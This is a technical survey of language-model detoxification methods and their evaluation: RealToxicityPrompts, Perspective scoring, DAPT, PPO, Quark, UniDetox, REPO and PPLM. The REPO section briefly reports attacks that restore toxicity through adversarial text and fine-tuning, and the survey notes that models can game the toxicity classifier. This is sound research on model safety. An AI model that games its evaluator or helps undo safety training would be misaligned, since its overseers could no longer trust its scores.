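# Detoxification methods for language models compared by retraining, gradient access, auxiliary modules, prompt templates and optimality guarantees

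## How toxic output arises, how it is measured, and the five points of comparison

Detoxifying a language model means making it less likely to produce rude, hateful or threatening text while keeping its writing fluent. A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers build it by training a neural network on very large amounts of writing, much of it from the web. Some of that writing is abusive, and the model can reproduce the abuse, sometimes in response to a prompt that contains none. To reduce this, researchers have trained models further on cleaner text, adjusted them while they generate, used a second model alongside the first, and put descriptions of bad behaviour into the prompt.

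These methods differ in what they require from whoever runs the model. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, compared twelve methods in a table by five properties: retraining, gradients at inference, external models, templates and optimality guarantees. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, redrew the table with fourteen methods and changed one of the headings. The headings refer to parts of the text-generation process, so this section explains that process first.

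### From prompt to next token

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's input embedding, a vector (list of numbers). This vector has 1,280 numbers in GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the vectors it receives into new ones, called hidden states, mixing in information from earlier tokens. A layer's weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it does this.

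From the last hidden state the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it.

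A method that works by making small changes to logits can look strong at one sampling temperature and useless at another. If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.1, the first token's probability is above 0.9999, so sampling is close to deterministic. Raising the second logit by 0.5 increases that token's probability to 0.35 at temperature 1, but leaves it below 0.01 at temperature 0.1.

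Most experiments also cut off the unlikely tail of the distribution before sampling a token. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, usually 0.9.

A detoxification method can step in at six places on this path:

| Place | What a method can do there |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | Train the model further, so that it computes different probabilities from then on |
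| Prompt | Add words that describe wanted or unwanted behaviour |
| Input embeddings | Shift the numbers slightly while the words stay the same |
| Hidden states | Push the internal vectors away from a region associated with toxic text |
| Logits | Lower the scores of some tokens, or rule them out |
| Finished text | Score the continuation and draw another if it fails |

Which of these methods can be used depends on how much access the user has to the model. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which provided log probabilities for only the top 100 tokens at each step and no access to the hidden states or weights.

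### Why harmless openings turn toxic

Most of the evidence that ordinary prompts can lead language models to produce toxic text comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took sentences from an open replica of GPT-2's training data, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and scored them with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range and kept the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 prompts counted as toxic themselves and 77,000 did not.

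Five models then wrote 25 continuations per prompt: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, and CTRL in two settings, one for general web text and one for Wikipedia. Depending on the model, between 44% and 60% of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. For GPT-2 the figure was 48% of prompts, not of all continuations. If each continuation independently had a 2.6% chance of being toxic, about 48% of prompts would lead to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

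Over a third of the non-toxic prompts are openings of sentences that scored as toxic when complete. By construction, half of the 100,000 sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only 22,000 prompts did, which leaves at least 27,000 non-toxic prompts taken from toxic sentences. Training rewards a model for continuing text the way its writers did, so a toxic continuation of such a prompt is in one sense a good prediction. Among the prompts that led every model to produce toxic text, Gehman and colleagues noticed innocuous ones that ended in an opening quotation mark or in a phrase such as "full of".

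Even without a prompt, each of the five models could be expected to exceed a toxicity score of 0.5 at least once in 100 outputs. Gehman and colleagues traced this to the training text. In GPT-2's training data, 4.3% of documents scored as toxic, and at least 40,000 documents were pages shared on a forum that Reddit later quarantined. When the researchers trained GPT-2 further on only toxic documents, the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation rose from 48% to 77%, which is good evidence that training text helps cause toxic output. Without a prompt, CTRL in its Wikipedia setting was clearly less toxic than the other models, but with prompts it was nearly as toxic (44%). Banning a list of swearwords and slurs lowered GPT-2's rate only from 48% to 43%.

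Newer models still produce toxic text. On the hardest prompts in the collection, Saglam and Kalogerias found at least one toxic continuation in three tries for 62% of prompts with Llama 3.1-8B and 30% with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, compared with 64% for the older GPT-2 Large. Those models had no safety training. But Ko and colleagues tested the version of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had tuned to follow instructions, and it still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 89% of the hardest prompts.

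### The standard test

Later papers mostly follow the procedure of Liu and colleagues, who sampled 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, had each method write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and scored the continuations with Perspective. Later work adds the "challenging" subset, which originally contained 1,225 prompts for which each of the five 2020 models had produced at least one continuation with a score of 0.9. The version that Saglam and Kalogerias used has 1,199. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves, so they test whether a method can turn the text civil in the middle of an abusive sentence, while the non-toxic prompts test whether it can keep ordinary text civil.

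#### What Perspective scores

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of a kind that tends to drive people out of a conversation. The classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, and researchers call a text toxic above 0.5. (Gehman and colleagues wrote "at least 0.5" in places, but their code used "above".)

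Gehman and colleagues read the Perspective score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) rejects that reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic, a proportion found in no real body of text. The paper argues that the score reflects the classifier's confidence under an assumed even split, not how severe a text is or how many readers would object. The 0.5 threshold is better treated as a convention.

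Perspective's scores agree fairly well with human judgments, but less well on machine-written text. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that three of its authors agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 human-written documents but only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. The correlation between their judgments and the scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88% figure to support the threshold, but detoxification experiments score machine-written text, so the 80% figure applies.

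Perspective's errors are also systematic. It scores each text in isolation, so it cannot distinguish an insult from a quotation or a reclaimed slur. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that it overrates the toxicity of text that is in African-American English or mentions gay people, and that it misses hatred expressed without crude words. A method can therefore score as less toxic just by avoiding the vocabulary that triggers the classifier.

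Perspective scores also drift because Jigsaw retrained the classifier over the years, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023. The number counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was unchanged. Rescoring also lowered the average maximum toxicity of one detoxification method, UDDIA, from 0.332 to 0.236 a few months after its publication. Scores from different dates are therefore not comparable, and rescoring will be impossible after Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, the date given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

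#### The measures, with a small example

Papers report two numbers for toxicity. Average maximum toxicity takes the highest score among a prompt's continuations and averages it over prompts. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5. Take two prompts with three continuations each, and these invented scores:

| | First | Second | Third | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
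| Prompt A | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Prompt B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The average maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.535. One of the two prompts has a continuation above 0.5, so the toxic rate is 0.5. The mean of all six scores is only 0.29. Both standard measures are higher because they use only the highest score for each prompt. If a method changes a single word and lowers the 0.62 to 0.48, the toxic rate falls from 0.5 to zero, but the average maximum falls only to 0.465. A result based only on the toxic rate may therefore reflect many small score changes that cross the threshold.

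Both measures rise with the number of continuations, since each one is another chance at a toxic output, and a higher temperature makes the continuations more varied. Saglam and Kalogerias tested the unmodified GPT-2 Large on the challenging prompts. With three continuations at temperature 0.1, it had an average maximum toxicity of 0.591 and a toxic rate of 0.639. With 25 continuations at temperature 1.0, these rose to 0.912 and 0.991. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking these settings first.

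A model that answered every prompt with "the the the" would score beautifully on toxicity, so papers also report perplexity as a stand-in for fluency. A larger model reads the continuation and assigns each token a probability given the text before it. For n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | everything before xₜ) )

If the larger model gives four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the three continuations of prompt A have perplexities 4, 8 and 6 and those of prompt B have 5, 9 and 10, the reported figure is the mean of all six, 7.

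Lower perplexity is better only up to a point, because predictable, repetitive text also scores low. The score also depends on which model computes it. GPT-2 Large's output is usually scored with the larger GPT-2 XL. Saglam and Kalogerias score every model they test with a larger model from the same family, which gives 3.54 for Llama 3.1-8B and 4.28 for Qwen3-4B on the challenging prompts. When they used one Qwen model to score all the outputs, the order reversed, with 4.46 for Llama and 4.09 for Qwen. Perplexity can therefore be used to compare methods applied to one model, but it is a poor guide across model families.

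#### KL divergence

Perplexity checks fluency after the fact. Some methods build the concern into the procedure, by penalising any departure from the base model's own probabilities. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution p and the base model's distribution q over the same tokens,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. If the base model gives two tokens 0.5 each and a method changes this to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters.

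When the KL penalty takes the method's distribution first, removing a token that the base model seldom used adds little to the penalty. Ruling out a token of probability 0.01, and scaling up the rest in proportion, adds about 0.01. Promoting a token to which the base model gave almost no probability adds far more. This suits detoxification reasonably well, since the aim is to delete some words without introducing odd ones. However, the penalty also favors staying close to the base model in the middle of an abusive sentence, where the base model's predictions are a poor reference.

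### The five points of comparison

Both tables come from papers that compare their own proposed method with its rivals, which is a reason to look closely at how each heading is defined.

A method involves **retraining** if it changes the weights of the base model. Training a separate, smaller model does not count. Retraining is done before the model is used, and it takes data, hardware and permission to alter the model. It must be repeated for each new base model, but the altered model can then generate text at its ordinary speed.

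**Gradients at inference** are computed while the model generates text. A gradient measures how much a score, such as a classifier's estimate of toxicity, would change if each of many numbers inside the model changed slightly. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule backwards through the network, which requires access to the model's internals and extra computation for every text. This heading excludes gradients used earlier to train a component, and estimates made by running the model forwards several times and comparing the scores.

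Only the third heading changed. Ko and colleagues asked whether a method needs an **external model** at training or inference. Saglam and Kalogerias ask whether it needs a **learned auxiliary module**, such as a reward model (which scores how well a text has a desired attribute), a probe, a classifier or a learned subspace. The new wording is broader. For example, a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text that researchers fit inside the base model's own hidden states is not an external model, but it is a learned module because it is learned from labelled examples. Methods that use an existing toxicity classifier during generation are hard to categorize under either wording, because the classifier is a learned component but the method's user did not have to train it.

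A **prompt template** is hand-written text placed before the input, such as a sentence describing what follows as hateful or threatening. Templates need no training data or access to weights, but they depend on the writer's choice of words and on the model responding to them as intended.

**Optimality guarantee** differs in kind from the other four, which record what a method demands. Here the tables record whether anyone has proved that the method solves a stated mathematical problem. A typical problem is to choose the next-token probabilities p that maximise

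Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ − (1/β) KL(p‖q)

where rᵢ rates how desirable token i is, q is the base model's distribution, and β sets how far the method may stray from it. A proof can show that a certain formula gives the best possible p. It cannot show that the ratings r are accurate, or that choosing well one token at a time yields the least toxic sentence. Ko and colleagues mark a guarantee "known" or "unknown", and "unknown" records only the absence of a proof, which is compatible with the method working better in practice than one that has a proof.

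## Retraining the model: filtered text, toxicity rewards and edited representations

The most direct way to detoxify a language model is to train it further. This changes the values of the weights but not their number, so generating text takes no extra computation. The methods differ mainly in the training signal, which can greatly affect the result. In one comparison on non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 Large had a toxic rate of 36% after retraining on clean text and about 4% after retraining to lower a toxicity score.

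### Training on filtered text

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues training a model with its original next-token objective on text from one domain, which for detoxification is nontoxic text. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score the open replica of GPT-2's training data for toxicity, then trained GPT-2 further on the least toxic 2%, about 150,000 of 7.5 million documents.

This objective has no term for toxicity. Abusive words lose probability only because they are rare in the filtered documents and the next-token probabilities must add up to one. The filtered text also has few examples of how to continue a sentence that is already abusive, which probably explains why DAPT reduces toxicity so little on toxic prompts.

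Ko and colleagues' table lists DAPT as needing no external model at training or inference. This is generous, because DAPT uses the Perspective classifier to select its training documents. The table lists Quark, which uses the same classifier as a reward, as needing an external model. The only difference is that DAPT uses the classifier only before training starts.

The choice of clean training text also affects toxicity. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022), Wang, Ping and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on online comments that human annotators had labelled non-toxic. Its toxic rate rose from 59% to 61%, probably because those comments still had much higher Perspective toxicity scores than the other training sets.

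#### The study up to 530 billion parameters

The same study compared five models, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Before detoxification, their toxic rates on the full set of RealToxicityPrompts were all between 57% and 59%, which suggests that toxicity comes from the training data and not from the size of the model. But the larger models were harder to detoxify. DAPT lowered the smallest model's toxic rate from 57% to 37%, but the largest model's only from 59% to 49%.

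Wang and colleagues got better results by having each model write its own training text. In the most effective version, the model wrote documents without a prompt, and the researchers used the first halves of the least toxic ones as prompts for more text. They scored the results with Perspective, discarded the more toxic half and trained the model on the remaining 50,000 documents. With a third as many documents as DAPT, this brought the smallest model down to 30% and the largest to 43%. A model's own writing is text it is likely to generate, so training on the clean part changes the probabilities that matter most during generation.

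Training the 530-billion-parameter model on twice as much self-generated text lowered its toxic rate further, to 41%. Going through the original text five times instead of three lowered it to 39%, but the model then lost 5.8 percentage points of accuracy on nine unrelated tasks, compared with 2.0 points after three passes. None of this training helped much on toxic prompts, where the rate was 88% before training and still 76% after five passes.

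The researchers also tried adapters, small extra layers inserted into the network, training only these layers and keeping the original weights fixed. With adapters trained on self-generated text, the largest model had a toxic rate of 41% and a perplexity of 7.22 on ordinary text, compared with 43% and 7.86 when all its weights were trained. The two approaches hardly differed for the model with 8.3 billion parameters. Unlike retraining the existing weights, adding adapters slightly increases the computation needed during generation.

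Retraining also combines well with methods applied during generation. When Wang and colleagues sampled up to four continuations from the 1.3-billion-parameter model and stopped at the first non-toxic one, its toxic rate fell from 59% to 39%. Retraining on self-generated text alone reduced the rate to 37%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 21%.

The same classifier, Perspective, filtered the training text and graded the results, so a human check was important. Crowd workers rated 5,700 continuations from 19 models and decoding set-ups, and the average rating for each correlated at 0.97 with its average Perspective score. This supports Perspective's ranking of the models, but it is weaker evidence about individual texts. The workers also saw only the continuations that Perspective had scored as the most toxic of 25.

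### Training against a toxicity score

DAPT uses a classifier once, to choose documents. Reinforcement learning uses it throughout training, on whatever the model currently writes. The best-known algorithm of this kind is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI also used for InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained on human rankings of its answers. For detoxification, the reward r(x, y) is high when y is a civil continuation of prompt x. Training looks for weights θ that maximise

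E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) KL(p_θ ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the base model, p_θ is the model being trained, and E is the average over continuations sampled from p_θ. As in the earlier single-token problem, β controls how far p_θ can move from p₀.

In practice the program samples a continuation, scores it and subtracts (1/β) log(p_θ(y|x) / p₀(y|x)) from the score. Suppose β is 10 and a continuation with a reward of 0.9 is now 20 times as likely as under the base model. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the net reward is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. PPO then makes continuations more likely if their net reward is above the expected reward and less likely if it is below, and it limits the size of each update. Estimating the expected reward usually takes another network. According to *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), such additional models often double the number of weights to train.

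#### What "known" means for PPO

Ko and colleagues credit PPO with a known optimum because this objective has an exact solution, which the section on SASA derives:

p*(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y))

The best possible model multiplies each continuation's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a prompt has only two continuations, originally equally likely: a civil one with reward 1 and a toxic one with reward 0. The best possible model gives the toxic continuation a probability of 0.12 when β = 2 and less than 0.0001 when β = 10.

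PPO only approximates this solution. Rescaling requires a sum over all possible continuations, and with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens there are roughly 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens. PPO instead samples some continuations, uses them to estimate how to change the weights, changes the weights slightly and samples again. The estimates are noisy, and training has to stop at some point. The known solution, p*, is the target of training, but nothing in the formula ensures that the network reaches it or behaves the same way on prompts outside the training data.

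#### Quark

Quark pursues a similar goal with ordinary next-token training. It repeats a loop:

1. The model writes continuations for the training prompts, and Perspective scores them.
2. The program sorts all the continuations collected so far by score and divides them into five equal groups, or quantiles. Each quantile has its own special token.
3. The model trains on continuations from every quantile, with the quantile's token placed before the prompt. It thereby learns which kind of text goes with which token.
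4. The model writes new continuations with the token of the least toxic quantile in front, and these join the collection.

As the collection fills with cleaner text, the standard for the top quantile rises. After training, the user always supplies the top quantile's token. The token's embedding is learned and nobody writes a description of the wanted behaviour, so the token is not a prompt template as the table uses the term.

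For a continuation y from quantile k with token r_k, the training maximises

log p_θ(y | x, r_k) − λ Σₜ KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ)

where λ weights the penalty and the sum runs over the positions in the continuation. Quark computes the divergence exactly at each position, while PPO estimates it from samples. It also puts the base model first, which reverses PPO's order and makes it costlier to suppress a word. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the others scale up in proportion, the divergence is about 0.036 in Quark's order and 0.009 in PPO's.

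Lu, Welleck and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with both methods on 85,000 prompts. They tested it on the usual 10,000 non-toxic prompts and on story openings from a separate dataset to see whether the reduction in toxicity carried over.

| | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Toxic rate, story openings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 61.0% |
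| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 | 36.3% |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 4.8% |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 1.8% |

Quark has no optimality proof, yet it beat PPO on both toxicity and perplexity. PPO may still have reached its optimum, since the two runs may have balanced reward and penalty differently. But the result shows that a "known" in the table is a poor predictor of performance.

The gap between DAPT and the other two is harder to interpret, because the DAPT scores on the standard prompts come from Liu and colleagues' earlier experiments and Perspective may have changed before the other two were scored. Such a change could explain part of the gap, but it could hardly account for a tenfold difference. The same problem affects Ko and colleagues' results, which include an average maximum toxicity of only 0.327 for GPT-2 Large but reuse the 2022 figures for PPO and Quark. Both methods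 look weaker there than in the original comparison.

A more serious doubt is that PPO and Quark were trained on the same score used to evaluate them. A model can learn to score well on Perspective without its text becoming less toxic to a human reader. In a human evaluation on the standard prompts, raters judged Quark's text less toxic than DAPT's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%. They split the same way between Quark and PPO. Quark did better against the unmodified GPT-2, by 21% to 7%, and beat both DAPT and PPO on the story openings. Most continuations of non-toxic prompts are harmless whatever the method, so pairwise judgments have less room to differ than the worst score out of 25. Even so, a tenfold advantage on the automatic measure that disappears in human ratings is a reason to distrust the size of the automatic gain.

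#### ADLM

ADLM, a 2023 method, combines retraining with control during generation. According to Ko and colleagues, the developer adds an embedding for an attribute such as "toxic", one extra transformer block that projects the model's internal vectors into a new space, and a small classifier that predicts the attribute there. The developer must also retrain the model's output layer. During generation, the attribute embedding and the extra block are used to identify which tokens to suppress. Ko and colleagues mark ADLM as needing retraining but no external model, which is fair under their heading. The extra block and the classifier would count under the revised heading, "learned auxiliary module".

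### Making better training text

Wang and colleagues improved on DAPT by changing the text and keeping the training procedure. Two recent methods go further in the same direction.

#### UniDetox

Most retraining must be repeated for each new model. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a single set of texts that would detoxify any model. They first made a toxic version of GPT-2 XL by training it on 25,150 examples of hate speech. Then they generated text from the original GPT-2 XL, favouring tokens that were more probable under the original than under the toxic version. To keep the text readable, they excluded any token less than a tenth as probable as the original model's most probable token. This produced 640 texts of at most 256 tokens each.

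The texts are surprisingly ordinary. The published examples include a story about a football academy in Kansas City, a discussion of climate models and an advertisement for motorcycle tours. None of them explains how to be polite. The reason for expecting them to work is mathematical. If θ_base and θ_toxic are the weights of the two versions, then for small differences between them

log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x) ≈ −(θ_toxic − θ_base) · ∇ log p_base(x)

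The left side is the score the method uses to choose text. The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on text x moves the weights. When the score is high, training on x therefore moves the weights in the opposite direction from training on hate speech. This argument applies only to small changes in the model that produced the text. Experiments are needed to show whether the texts also work on a model with a different architecture.

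The experiments used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, and measured toxicity with the open classifier Detoxify instead of Perspective. With settings tuned only on GPT-2 XL, UniDetox lowered the toxic rate from 78% to 28% on OPT-6.7B, from 60% to 33% on Falcon-7B and from 58% to 29% on Llama 2-7B. DExperts did slightly better on Falcon (30%), but its output had a perplexity of 28.7, compared with 7.9 for UniDetox.

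These results depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At a fifth of that learning rate, Llama 2's toxic rate fell only to 55%. Some of the effect also did not depend on the choice of text. Training on plain GPT-2 XL output, with no toxic model involved, lowered Falcon's toxic rate from 60% to 46%, although it barely changed Llama 2's.

The stronger setting also made the models more repetitive. The number of distinct two-word sequences in Llama 2's output, relative to its length, fell from 0.42 to 0.24. Its perplexity improved slightly, from 8.56 to 7.70, which can happen when text becomes repetitive. In 3,000 steps of eight texts each, the model goes through the 640 texts more than 37 times, so some loss of variety is to be expected.

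#### Rewriting the data

Another approach is to detoxify the data before a model learns from it. The older method filters out toxic documents before pretraining, but this also discards their non-toxic content, and correcting a poorly chosen filter requires retraining from scratch. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead rewrite toxic passages and try to keep their meaning.

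The pipeline uses Qwen2.5-3B to rephrase each toxic text politely, and runs a smaller model trained on hate speech alongside it. At each token, it measures how far the two models' predictions diverge and lowers the logits of the tokens that the toxic model favours most. The greater the divergence, the more tokens it suppresses and the more strongly it does so. It repeats this at several temperatures and keeps the version with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

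Training on the rewritten text lowered GPT-2 XL's toxic rate from 54% to 18% on ToxiGen prompts about the groups that the training data covered. (The abstract's starting figure of 42% is the rate for UniDetox, the strongest competing method.) Llama 2-7B's rate fell from 59% to 16%. Most of the reduction comes from suppressing toxic tokens. In a simplified version with a single temperature, politely rephrased text alone lowered GPT-2 XL's rate to 48%, and adding the suppression lowered it to 28%.

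The paper presents this as a way to clean pretraining data so that models never acquire toxicity, but its experiments do not test that. All four models had already been pretrained on ordinary web text before the researchers trained them further on rewritten hate speech, so the results support a better form of DAPT. The rewritten texts and the test prompts are also similar, since both consist largely of short statements about social groups. Toxic rates did fall (from 40% to 19% for GPT-2 XL) on prompts about people with disabilities, a category missing from the training data, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a new category of the same sort of text, not a new domain.

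The side effects were larger than with UniDetox. Llama 2's perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4 and its share of distinct two-word sequences fell by half, so its 25 continuations became odder and more alike. The researchers report that stronger detoxification can make outputs formulaic and remove sarcasm and emotional force.

### Erasing toxic features from the hidden states

Quark's training includes the most toxic quantile, so the retrained model can still generate such text. Putting that quantile's token in front of a prompt would presumably elicit it. Other methods have the same weakness in a less obvious form, because they make toxic output unlikely without removing the model's ability to produce it. This matters for models with public weights, since users routinely train them further.

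Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, set out to remove the machinery. Their method, REPO, trains on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one civil and one toxic. The standard way to use such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred continuation relative to the other. REPO works on the hidden states instead. A small network called a discriminator looks at the hidden state of each token in the model's last layer and guesses whether it belongs to a toxic or a civil continuation. The discriminator learns to guess well, while the language model learns to make it fail. In outline, the language model minimises

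α · (departure from the original model on civil text) − (1 − α) · (the discriminator's error)

where α sets the balance. The first term is a KL divergence, and without it the model could fool the discriminator by making all its hidden states meaningless. The reasoning behind the second term is simple. Since the logits come from the last hidden state, a state that is the same in the middle of an insult as in the middle of a civil sentence yields the same next-token probabilities, and the insult does not continue.

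On GPT-2 Small, REPO lowered the average Perspective score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.51 to 0.19, and perplexity on Wikipedia text barely moved (28.0 to 28.2). On the larger GPT-2 Medium it reached 0.206, only a little better than DPO's 0.224. The clearer advantage appeared when the researchers tried to undo the detoxification:

| GPT-2 Medium (0.513 before detoxification) | REPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
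| After detoxification | 0.206 | 0.224 |
| After further training on ten toxic examples | 0.294 | 0.357 |
| With adversarial text optimised to restore toxicity | 0.208 | 0.660 |
| After removing the direction in which the hidden states had shifted | 0.308 | 0.315 |

REPO held up far better against adversarial text, somewhat better against further training, and not meaningfully better against the last attack. On Google's Gemma 2B, a newer model, REPO again had the lowest scores, but DPO was also fairly robust. Ten toxic examples raised DPO's score from 0.244 to 0.304 and REPO's from 0.215 to 0.257. REPO's edits are therefore more durable but not permanent, and the evidence covers only models of up to about two billion parameters.

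Erasure could also make a model worse at recognising abuse if its last layer no longer separates abuse from civil speech. Models need to recognise abuse to moderate a forum or warn a user. The edited model would probably also be a poor base for SASA, which uses that separation to steer the model's output.

### What retraining costs

People who can only send prompts to a company's model can't retrain it, and retraining takes far more hardware than generating text. Wang and colleagues report that the 530-billion-parameter model generated text on 16 Nvidia A100 chips, but backpropagation through it needed 280 because of its memory requirements.

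Retraining must be repeated for each new model and often for each change of policy. Ko and colleagues point out that a developer who wants PPO to optimise for factual accuracy instead of civility must train again with a new reward. UniDetox reduces the time needed to move to a new model. Preparing its toxic model and training four models took about four and a half hours on one A100, while two rival methods needed 23.5 hours to train a toxic version of each model. A new definition of toxicity would still require new hate-speech data, a new toxic model and new texts.

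Retraining can also damage a model's other abilities. The studies below measured accuracy, in percent, on tasks unrelated to toxicity. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Method | Model | Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAPT | 530 billion parameters | Nine tasks | 64.6 | 63.4 |
| Self-generated text | 530 billion parameters | Nine tasks | 64.6 | 62.6 |
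| UniDetox | Llama 2-7B | MMLU | 41.7 | 36.3 |
| Rewritten data | Llama 2-7B | MMLU | 40.9 | 38.6 |
| REPO | Gemma 2B | MMLU | 41.8 | 42.2 |

UniDetox lowered Llama 2's MMLU score by 5.5 points, about a third of what the model had scored above the 25% expected from guessing. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different version of the test, the drop was only 2.2 points. REPO's result is the most encouraging, although it comes from a small model whose score started at 42% and had little room to fall.

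Accuracy tests can also miss damage that affects particular groups. A filter based on Perspective tends to remove harmless text that mentions minorities along with the abuse, leaving less of that harmless text to train the model on. To check for this effect, Wang and colleagues measured their 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences about people from four ethnic groups. Perplexity rose by 10% for sentences about Hispanic people and by 9% to 10% for the other three groups, so the increase was nearly equal across groups. But Wikipedia is a mild test because it contains little of the slang and dialect that Perspective is most likely to misjudge.

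## PPLM: steering with gradients while the model writes

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which uses gradients during generation to adjust the model's internal state for the current text. Retraining uses gradients to change the weights once, which affects everything the model writes afterwards. PPLM leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can steer an existing model's topic, sentiment or toxicity by attaching a small classifier.

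The target comes from Bayes' rule. The language model gives p(x), the probability of a text x. A second, much smaller attribute model gives p(a|x), the probability that the text has an attribute a, such as being civil. The distribution to sample from is

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

Computing this exactly would mean scoring every possible text. PPLM approximates it with small corrections before each token.

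### One token, step by step

In every layer, a transformer computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to draw information from it. Programs store these vectors to avoid recomputing them. The stored keys and values make up the history H, and the earlier text influences later tokens only through H. PPLM shifts this history by an amount ΔH, which starts at zero:

1. The model runs forward and computes probabilities for the next token.
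2. The program feeds the average of all token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, back into the model as a stand-in for the next token. The classifier then scores the average of the last-layer hidden states.
3. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the score with respect to the history.
4. The program adds a small step in the improving direction to ΔH. It repeats the scoring and the update 3 to 10 times.
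5. The model runs forward with the shifted history, and the program samples a token.

The update in step 4 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

The gradient g points in the direction that raises the attribute's log-probability fastest, and the step size α sets the strength of the steering. Dividing by the gradient's length ‖g‖, separately in each layer, keeps a large gradient from causing a very large step. With γ = 1, every step has length α. The detoxification runs used ten steps of 0.02, so the total shift in a layer was at most 0.2 per token.

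These steps alone can lead to garbled text that happens to score well, so PPLM has two safeguards. The first adds a KL penalty to the objective, with a weight of 0.01, for departing from the unmodified model's next-token probabilities. The second mixes the modified probabilities p̃ with the original ones p just before sampling:

p_final ∝ p̃^w · p^(1−w)

The detoxification runs used w = 0.9, at which mixing undoes much of the shift's increase in an odd token's probability but little of its decrease in an insult's. If the shift has raised an odd token from 0.0001 to 0.1, mixing brings it back to about 0.05. If the shift has lowered an insult from 0.2 to 0.01, mixing raises it only to 0.014. Mixing can't compensate for a step size that is far too large, though. When Dathathri and colleagues steered a text about potatoes towards science with α = 0.1, ten times their usual setting for topics,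 GPT-2 repeated the word "experiment" until the end.

### The classifier or word list

PPLM follows the gradient of a score, log p(a|x). The simplest score is the logarithm of the total probability of the words in a list. It requires no training, and steering with it also made related words outside the list more common. The paper used word lists for topics and a trained classifier for toxicity, which is harder to capture in a list.

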